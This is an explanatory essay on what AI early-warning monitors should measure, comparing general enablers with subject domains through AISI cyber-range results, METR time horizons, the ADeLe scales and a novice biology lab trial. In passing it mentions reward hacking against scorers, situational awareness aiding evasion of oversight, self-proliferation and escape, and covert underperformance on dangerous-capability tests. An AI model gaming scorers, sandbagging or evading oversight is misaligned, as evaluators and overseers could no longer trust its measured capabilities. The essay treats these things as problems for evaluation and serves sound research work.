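# Tracking general AI capabilities or subject domains: what an early-warning monitor should measure

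## General enablers, subject domains and what a monitor is for

An early-warning monitor for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of measurements, repeated as new models appear, meant to give people time to act before AI systems gain a capability that could do serious harm. Its users might include a company deciding whether to release a model, a regulator, or a ministry that has to protect hospitals and power grids. Nobody can measure everything, so those who run the monitor have to choose what to track. One option is to track *general enablers*, abilities that raise performance in many subject domains at once, such as completing long tasks, using tools, learning from feedback and situational awareness. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. The other option is to track *subject domains*, areas of knowledge or activity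 in which AI can act or do harm, such as cyber offence, biology or software engineering.

*An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), a Google DeepMind post, describes model testing as a way to identify risks while developers can still change how they train, release and secure a model. The longer paper behind the post, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), adds that before a large training run, a developer can test earlier or smaller models and try to forecast what the large one will be able to do. A measurement that changes only after a capability has arrived is therefore useless for warning, even if it is accurate.

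A British case from December 2026 shows what a late warning can look like. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious defences. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on the first attempt. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence authority, then urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, take offline any old systems they cannot patch or monitor, and practise responding to incidents. That is probably months of work for a large organisation, and a better forecast would have let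 it start sooner.

The result still gave some advance warning. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on the public versions, and attackers face fewer restrictions with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 tests, and AISI has since measured narrower gaps. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI estimates open-weight models may have comparable cyber capabilities in 2027. Decision-makers can plan around a named capability with a rough date.

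### One break-in, taken apart

Finding a flaw in a company's network and exploiting it to take control of the network requires knowledge of computer security. It also requires the ability to carry out many steps in order, use tools, and recover when a step fails.

AISI measures parts of this separately. Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time by having a model find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". A cyber range is a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results on both for Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step range that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours,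 Mythos Preview reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

A little arithmetic shows why the length of the chain matters so much. Suppose an attacker succeeds at each step with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole attack then succeeds with probability *p*³². At *p* = 0.9 that is about 3%. Now let the attacker notice each failure and try once more. The chance of getting past any one step rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the chance of finishing rises to about 72%. The attacker's knowledge of security is the same in both cases. (Real steps are not independent, and a blocked attacker can often look for another way round, so the figures are only an illustration.)

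Zero Energy demanded more of the models because its builders did not plant an attack route. The models received only an objective and administrative control of the machines in the research part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they drew on domain knowledge of protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. But they also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. These skills would be just as useful for debugging a compiler. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours.

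Tests of isolated skills alone would have shown only a modest gap between GPT-6 Astra and an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that Sol's average success rate was 94% in simulated network attack and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. The gap was much larger on Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

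The evidence doesn't quite show that Sol had the knowledge and lacked the enablers. Two models can both score near 100% on a test and still differ in knowledge, and an attack with no planted route may require deeper security expertise than the isolated challenges do. The range was also easier than a real target in some ways, because no human defenders watched it and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

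Other testers make the same separation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 40 challenges that test single offensive skills and 10 that run from reconnaissance through to what an attacker does after breaking in. The long ones remained mostly unsolved. Given how hard the tasks were, the report concludes that the harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act) was probably not to blame. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open set of cyber ranges, argues for long tests because people will struggle to see the risk early if their tests never require a system to move from an outside foothold to several machines inside. Defensive work involves the same mixture. AISI describes a model that found, for under £150 in computing charges, a misconfiguration that an attacker could exploit only by chaining five independent steps. The institute's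 engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### Sorting an early list

Early lists of what to test for did not separate the two kinds of ability. The best known is the table of nine dangerous capabilities in the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. The right-hand column below, which is not in the paper, sorts them by the definitions above.

| Capability | What it could include | Kind |
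|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, evading detection | Domain |
| Weapons acquisition | Gaining access to weapons or helping to build new ones | Domain |
| Political strategy | Planning to gain and use influence among many actors | Domain, with much planning in it |
| Long-horizon planning | Multi-step plans, adapted to obstacles, across many domains | Enabler |
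| Situational awareness | Knowing that it is a model, and whether it is in training, testing or use | Enabler |
| Deception | Building and maintaining believable falsehoods | Neither cleanly |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shaping beliefs, getting people to act against their inclination | Neither cleanly |
| AI development | Building new AI systems or adapting existing ones | Neither cleanly |
| Self-proliferation | Escaping its environment, earning money, running copies or other AI systems | Neither cleanly |

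Persuasion, deception, AI development and self-proliferation are hard to classify as general enablers or subject domains, for different reasons. Persuasion can be the harm itself, as in a campaign to spread a false story, or a means to it, as when an attacker talks an engineer into revealing a password. The same is true of deception. AI development looks like a domain because it has its own subject matter, machine learning, but a model that is good at it can help build better models, which raises performance everywhere else. Self-proliferation is more an outcome than an ability, because it would require a model to have cyber skills, some way of earning money, and the ability to sustain a long operation.

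Shevlane and colleagues chose the nine capabilities for different reasons. Most are useful for exerting influence or threatening security, and some, such as situational awareness, would help a misaligned system (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) evade human oversight. The researchers deliberately left out "many generically useful capabilities", such as browsing the internet and understanding text, while granting that these might matter. That omission was reasonable for a list of dangers but leaves a gap in a monitor, because browsing is an instance of tool use, and tool use is one of the things that turn knowledge into a completed attack. The researchers also expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, so testing each capability separately will miss something even if every test is right.

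Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), followed the paper and also mixes enablers with domains, listing situational awareness and self-proliferation next to cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its entry on situational awareness concerns whether models could reason about and modify the infrastructure around them, not whether they know they are being tested, so the same label can cover different measurements. In a domain test, the models could already solve various entry-level challenges but struggled with those that called for longer-range exploration and planning, so an enabler limited their performance. Domain thresholds can also include enablers. For example, one of the two conditions OpenAI uses to define its "Critical" cyber level is that a model can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish when given only a high-level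 goal.

### The terms of measurement

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A *human baseline* is a record of skilled people's performance on the same tasks, usually the time they take. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed.

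Researchers use baselines of this kind to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against two misreadings. The horizon is not how long the model works, since models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any two-hour job, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Even within those fields, results vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

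The *level* is the time horizon at one date. The *growth rate* is how fast the horizon rises, usually given as a *doubling time*, the calendar time it takes to double. Domains with the same growth rate can have very different levels. For example, a model might have a horizon of two hours in one domain and two minutes in another, a sixtyfold difference, with both doubling every four months. The weaker domain would need almost six doublings, or about two years, to reach the stronger one's current level. That lag may be the most useful number available to someone planning defences.

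*Uplift* is how much better people perform with AI help than without it, and measuring it requires an experiment with human participants. AISI tested the models alone on Zero Energy, so its result doesn't show how much they would help a human attacker. All of these figures also depend on the harness. AISI expected that a better harness, a bigger computing budget or a human steering the model could improve on its results, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes its advice to read them as "a floor, not a ceiling".

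The last term is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score that combines results from many benchmarks (41 as of June 2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that have taken several of them, and gives higher scores to models that do well on the harder ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

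Epoch AI intends a 10-point step to mean the same anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how people chart AI progress, disputes this by comparing the scale to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. The objection matters little for claims that one model is more capable than another, but it matters more for claims that progress has sped up.

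### Uneven progress

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but this doesn't show that a monitor could rely on whichever test is cheapest. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models in exactly the same order. Benchmarks from different categories agreed nearly as well as those from the same category. But as Epoch AI cautions, models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, which pushes the correlation up. Rank correlation also doesn't measure how capable the models are in each domain. Two tests can rank ten models identically even if the best model can handle hours of work in one domain and only a minute or two in the other.

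METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. Such uneven capability is usually called "jagged", and VentureBeat credits the phrase "jagged frontier" to the AI researcher Ethan Mollick. VentureBeat also quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index on models that can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still cannot reliably tell the time. The choice of domain can mislead badly. Epoch AI relays an argument from Tamay Besiroglu that a time-horizon analysis based on chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, when they could do almost no other tasks of that length.

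AI progress is uneven across general enablers too. By July 2026, the best models could already work through software tasks that take a skilled person many hours. That month, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark built on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI still struggles to learn from experience. A monitor that follows enablers therefore still has to choose which ones to measure, because scores may be rising for long tasks but weak for learning from feedback.

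## Deciding what to track: the arguments for enablers and for domains

Harm from AI always occurs in a particular domain, such as when attackers shut down a hospital's computers or someone releases a pathogen. The main arguments for testing general enablers, even though this can seem indirect, are that warnings come earlier and cover more domains. Those who prefer to test domains do so more because the warnings are easier to act on.

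### The case for enablers

One change in how developers build models can raise performance in many domains at once. An example is chain-of-thought training, which teaches a model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) compared 15 language models. The ones that reason this way did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at picking out the relevant information in a problem and working out what other people believe. Some of these gains appeared even in a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate a larger one. Separate teams watching cyber offence, biology and persuasion might have recorded three improvements without noticing their common cause.

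The same comparison also limits the argument. Scores for factual knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, and the small imitators lagged on knowledge even where they reasoned well. An advance in reasoning should therefore show up sooner in domains where models already know the facts. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, suggests AI research as one such domain in an early-2025 call for proposals on capability testing. It expects skill there to be a leading indicator of skill at other research, because machine-learning experiments give quick feedback, need little physical work and come with plenty of training data. That is useful, but a monitor still has to measure the other fields to find out how far behind they are, even if all of them are improving at similar rates.

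A second attraction of tracking enablers is that it covers threats nobody has listed. The 2023 list by Shevlane and colleagues had nine entries, and other harms are surely possible. A model that gets better at planning, using tools and recovering from failure will be more help with almost any project, including those on no list. Open Philanthropy asked for tests of a similar ability, which is mastering unfamiliar, adversarial environments, from new games to cyber threats, without being optimised for each.

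Tracking enablers gives little detail about any one domain. If planning ability doubles, a health ministry has reason to worry more, but it can't tell from that whether to buy vaccines or backup servers. Lists of enablers also have gaps. Zhou and colleagues describe models on 18 general scales, none of which measures tool use.

Cost also favours enablers. METR (2026), a post by a co-author of a laboratory trial on AI help for novices, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million. It gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a computer-based test of biology research skills, and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. General measurements can be smaller. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales predicted success about as well as the full set, and *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to pick smaller sets of test questions.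 Open Philanthropy hoped that evaluators could use cheap tests to decide when to run expensive ones.

The cheap test saves money only while its results track those of the expensive one, and checking that they do requires running both, probably several times. Open Philanthropy treated the relationship between the two as an open research question, including whether it changes as models grow or their architecture changes.

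Perhaps the best argument for enablers is that knowledge does harm only when a person or system can use it to complete an action. The break-in at Zero Energy showed this for cyber offence. In biology, AISI reports that models have far surpassed PhD-level experts, who scored 38%, on its written questions, but warns that "knowledge alone is far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give. A monitor that measured only knowledge would have raised the alarm in both fields well before the danger was as large as the scores implied.

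But the skills needed to follow through on a task differ by domain. An agent that learns to repair its own tools on a computer network learns very little from that about keeping cells alive in a dish. General persistence helps with both, but an agent that fails at the cell work may lack something other than persistence.

### Monitoring by general ability: the UK institute's list

UK AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, published in October 2025, shows what a monitor built on general abilities can look like. It summarises a longer report on what still stopped AI systems from being able to automate most cognitive labour. The researchers interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, reviewed the literature and held a workshop with the institute's research unit. They identified eight limitations and, for each, evidence that would indicate progress. The summary discusses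 the limitations under six headings, none of which is a subject domain.

| Limitation | Evidence that would indicate progress |
|---|---|
| Tasks whose results are hard to check | Wins in judged contests that no program can mark, such as some essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons; reasoning that shows deliberate efforts to stay on task |
| Messy, complex environments | Better results in field tests, such as putting a model in charge of a vending machine |
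| Reliability | Fewer false statements; success in long chains of reasoning |
| Adaptability, or learning on the job | Better use of long conversations; models that adjust their own parameters in real applications |
| Original insight | More AI-generated hypotheses that hold up; AI-written papers in top journals |

Most of the interviewees believed that scaling up large language models would be enough to reach the milestone. The institute chose them for that reason, because it wanted to study barriers in the relatively near future, and it warns readers not to take the result as the full range of expert opinion. This selection is defensible for early warning, because the scenario that leaves the least time most needs watching. But the list may be missing barriers that a sceptic about language models would have ranked highest.

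Some entries were soon out of date. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, the full report by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, dates its assessment to September 2025, and the summary said that people outperformed AI on tasks longer than a few hours. By July 2026 that was no longer true for software, but AI was still weak at learning from experience. Listing the enablers separately made this difference visible, whereas a single score for general capability would have combined the two.

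The suggested evidence varies in how much warning it would give. Laboratory methods that let a model adjust its own parameters could appear well before any product that learns while in use, so they are a decent leading indicator. A top journal's acceptance of a paper written by a model is more of a lagging indicator, because the model is probably months old by then.

The bigger difficulty is with the milestone of automating most cognitive labour. UK AISI thinks that reaching it would require further progress on every front, whereas a serious attack might need progress on only one or two. According to the post, models improve faster at tasks like mathematics and coding because a program can check the answers automatically, which gives developers a reliable signal to train on. Success in much of computer security can also be checked automatically, because an intrusion either works or it doesn't.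 A model could therefore become dangerous there while it still wrote mediocre essays and had no original scientific ideas. UK AISI itself doesn't rely on general abilities alone. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is organised around domains that matter for national security and public safety, and it found rapid improvement in all the ones tested.

### The case for domains

Harm depends on specific knowledge, materials and access. Although Open Philanthropy was interested in cheap general tests, it preferred to fund measurements of specific dangerous capabilities over measurements of their precursors. It rated a test of cyber offence above a test of general coding, and a test of the main bottlenecks in an attack above both. Biology has bottlenecks that no coding test measures. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale explains that putting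 genetic material into cells is not enough to get a working virus. An attacker also needs equipment, supplies, and the experience to see why an experiment has failed.

However, a test of bottlenecks depends on an accurate account of how an attack would unfold, and general progress can shift the bottleneck. If the obstacle is a novice's lack of manual skill, a model that can operate automated laboratory equipment could make that skill less important. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on a set of tasks that included laboratory automation. Someone tracking only the manual steps would have missed this.

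Tracking domains also makes it easier to say who should do what. Many developers have made if-then commitments, promises to take a stated action, such as pausing training or tightening security, if a model reaches a stated level of capability. The condition has to describe a harm specifically enough that someone will accept the burden of acting on it. The Virology Capabilities Test was specific enough. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that after the researchers sent their results to the main developers, xAI published a plan to add virology safeguards to its models, and OpenAI said that it had put new protections against biological risks into its latest releases. Anthropic reported the results without proposing specific measures, and Google declined to comment. A five-point rise on a general index seems unlikely to prompt a similar response.

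Domain results can also inform estimates of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters put the chance of a human-caused outbreak twice as high if AI help were found to make novices five times as successful in the laboratory. These estimates are guesses, but a minister can compare them with the price of a countermeasure.

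A company that waits for a domain threshold before it starts building safeguards will be late. METR distinguishes when a company should start building safeguards from when they must work reliably, and recent filters for chemical and biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A trend in general ability is less informative but appears earlier, and it may be good enough to justify starting.

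Developers can also use specialised data and practice to improve a model's skill in one domain, while its general score may hardly change. Cyber capability, for example, ran ahead of the wider trend in 2026. Performance in a domain can also fall below what general ability would suggest. Open Philanthropy asks how easily someone could adjust a model to do worse on one dangerous-capability test in a way that evaluators would struggle to detect. In both cases, anyone inferring domain performance from general ability would get the wrong answer.

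This is a strong reason to measure domains directly, but it is also a reason to track enablers, because they provide the trend against which domain results are judged. A monitor that knows roughly how well a model of a given general ability should do in chemistry can notice when one does much better and ask the developer why.

The remaining argument is that an average can hide a large gain in one domain. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten domains and a model scores 50 in each. If its score in one domain jumps to 90, the index rises from 50 to 54, just as it would if the model had improved by four points in every domain. People planning defences would treat those two events very differently.

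But domain scores are also averages. A "biology" score may combine recalling facts, designing an experiment and interpreting a photograph of a dish. Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of mixture in tests with much narrower labels. One set of civil-service examination questions, meant to measure logical reasoning, also required considerable ability on most of their other scales. Splitting the general score into domains therefore still leaves different abilities mixed within each score, and it may be better to ask what each question requires.

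### Predicting success from general scales

Zhou and colleagues do this with a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). The figures below are from their 2025 preprint. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

The method rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other minds. Five are for knowledge: natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and everyday life. The last two are for other sources of difficulty: how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Every scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, and each level has a written description and three sample questions. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was out of the room might rate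 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks because rating them by hand would cost too much. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on.

A model's ability comes from how its success rate falls as demand rises. For each scale, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one they are studying, and fit a curve of roughly this form:

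P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*)))

Here *d* is the demand level of the question, *a* is the model's ability and *k* is how steeply the probability of success falls as demand rises. When *d* equals *a*, that probability is one half. Ability is therefore similar to a 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Ability has an advantage over a percentage score because it doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, answered 62% of the selected natural-science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If a tester copied the hardest questions 500 times, the model's score would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

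The researchers train a small statistical model for each language model to predict its success on new questions. The statistical model takes a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and returns a probability of success. The researchers judge these predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average AUROC was 0.84 on the kinds of questions used in training, 0.81 when the researchers held back whole tasks, and 0.75 when they held back whole benchmarks. A language model they fine-tuned on the question text also scored 0.84 on the kinds of questions used in training, but 0.79 on the held-back tasks.

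So general scales predict performance on unseen material well above chance and better than the alternatives the researchers tried. But they are weakest in the case that matters most to a monitor, predicting how reasoning models will do on new benchmarks. When the researchers held back whole benchmarks, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, against 0.01 to 0.06 for the rest. One likely cause, which harder questions might fix, is that the best models still often succeeded at level 5, leaving too few failures to learn from. The battery was also entirely text, with few tasks in which a model has to act and adapt and only about 300 questions on modelling other minds. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1, which newer systems have long since overtaken.

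ADeLe's predictions draw on something close to subject domains as well as enablers, because five of its scales describe knowledge by field, although "natural sciences" is far broader than virology. The results support describing a model by a profile that includes both kinds of ability, but they don't show that measuring reasoning alone would predict a model's skill in biology. They also concern answers to written questions, and a model that answers these correctly may still be unable to complete a whole piece of work.

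### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured that distance. Their trial, run by the non-profit Active Site, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. All participants took the same four-hour course in using language models before they were assigned to a group.

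The participants, mostly undergraduates, then worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Before the participants started, the researchers registered completion of the three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) as the main outcome. The researchers judged samples without knowing which group had produced them.

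Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

Other results were more favorable to the language-model group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks that followed basic pipetting practice, and the language-model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, devised after the results were in, estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that access made success less likely, to 2.62.

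Most people would have expected more based on written tests from the same period. TIME reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial had access to both models.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested models of the same generation with novices who worked only at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, the novices with models beat the experts, who worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models.

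The two studies used different people and different measures of success, so subtracting one figure from the other would not be meaningful. The age of the models can't explain the contrast, but Hong and colleagues suggest several possible explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not recognise a bad answer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Some of what the participants needed was also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

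The trial is evidence against relying on written tests alone, whatever their subject. Some people cite it to show that general ability predicts little, but it counts at least as much against domain tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers the right domain and asks about practical problems, and it too was a poor guide to what novices could do in the lab.

### What nine completions can and cannot show

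Only nine people finished the core sequence, four in the language-model group and five in the group without language models. Because so few finished, the interval around the main comparison is wide. The success rate with language models could plausibly have been anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without them to more than two and a half times that rate.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12.0% and 27.0%, but these were still far too high. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

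The result is therefore good evidence against the large benefit that many experts expected from models of that period, but it is consistent with both no effect and a modest but important one. The pooled estimate puts the probability of some benefit at about 85%, but it comes from an analysis chosen afterwards and applies to a hypothetical typical task.

The trial also measured the models and their users together. METR points out that people may be slow to learn to use AI well, and that other developers may take months to build useful tools on top of a new model. Of the participants with language models, 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work for the models to examine. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use might not have helped much.

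The trial's participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. They were also novices, so the trial gives no estimate of how much AI would help a trained biologist, who starts much closer to success and can spot a wrong answer.

Evidence since then is mixed. When the UK government announced AISI's first trends report, it said that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. That fits poorly with the trial's main result, but better with its finding that people with language models got further through most of the steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cited the mid-2025 trial in September 2026 and described the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed.

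The Hindustan Times reports that by May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test. It is hard to say how novices would do with these models in a laboratory, because the trial had already shown that a model can score high on that test while the novices using it complete very few experiments. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. METR recommends large trials about every six months, to check whether results from the quicker tests given to each new model still mean what people think they mean. Most of the cost is fixed, so it is fairly cheap to add another model once a trial has recruited its participants.

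## Measuring the length of task an AI system can complete

METR's time horizon is the best-known measurement of a general enabler. It converts an AI system's passes and failures on many tasks into a length of time, such as two hours, which a minister can grasp more easily than a benchmark score. But the result depends on several assumptions about the tasks, the people who set the times and the shape of the curve fitted to the results. Some of these assumptions affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth rate, so anyone using it for early warning needs to know how METR produces it.

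### From tasks to a curve

METR first chooses a set of tasks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 estimates, released in January 2026, use 228. Typical instructions are "implement this function" and "train this classifier" (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Each task has an automatic scorer that marks an attempt as a success or a failure. METR wants tasks that can't be split into independent pieces, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another fault counts as one long task.

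The professionals who supply METR's human baselines work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This gives a single slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

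METR then chooses a harness for the model, adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model six times on every task in the main set. Each run ends when the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or computing. Software and human reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which a model passes by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task, and correct the scores. METR says the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR also doesn't test every model, and in September 2026 it still had no published horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A monitor that waits for METR's figures will sometimes be late for these reasons alone.

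Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With *t* for a task's human time, *h* for the model's 50% horizon and β for the success slope, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by e^β. Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, the step from 5 to 10 minutes counts as the same increase in difficulty as the step from 5 to 10 hours.

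Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and β = 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the model's 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than 120 minutes, or about 24 minutes. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than 120 minutes, so the odds of success are e^(−1.2), or about 0.30, and the probability is about 23%.

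By the same arithmetic, this model's 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

METR's headline method gives each model its own slope. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version with one slope for all models, which METR's Alexander Barry had tried earlier, better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. With a single slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon (a fifth, in the example), so the two must grow at the same rate. METR finds very similar trends for both even with separate slopes. The 80% horizon is useful to someone who cares about reliability, but it adds little evidence about how fast models are improving.

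### What a horizon of eight hours does not mean

A time horizon measures neither the share of jobs AI can do nor how long an agent runs. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do everyone's working day, or half of everyone's working days.

The people METR times are new to the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who needs longer than a colleague who already knows the code. A task that METR counts as eight hours might take that colleague much less time. Jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

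A success rate also hides differences among tasks of the same length, as GPT-5's results showed. These differences affect how much an attacker gains by retrying. If a model had a 23% chance on every eight-hour task, six attempts would produce at least one success about 79% of the time. If it always succeeded on 23% of the tasks and never on the rest, retrying would add nothing. METR's data are fairly close to the second case. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if all runs were independent and had the success rates that the curve predicts. Retrying therefore helps less than the curve suggests, but a defender also can't use the curve to identify which long tasks a model already does every time.

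### The series up to November 2026

Horizons have risen steeply since 2022. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's first analysis, published in March 2025, put the doubling time at about seven months for models released since 2019.

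In Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, more than doubling the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values, so the figures published with Time Horizon 1.1 in January are no longer exact.

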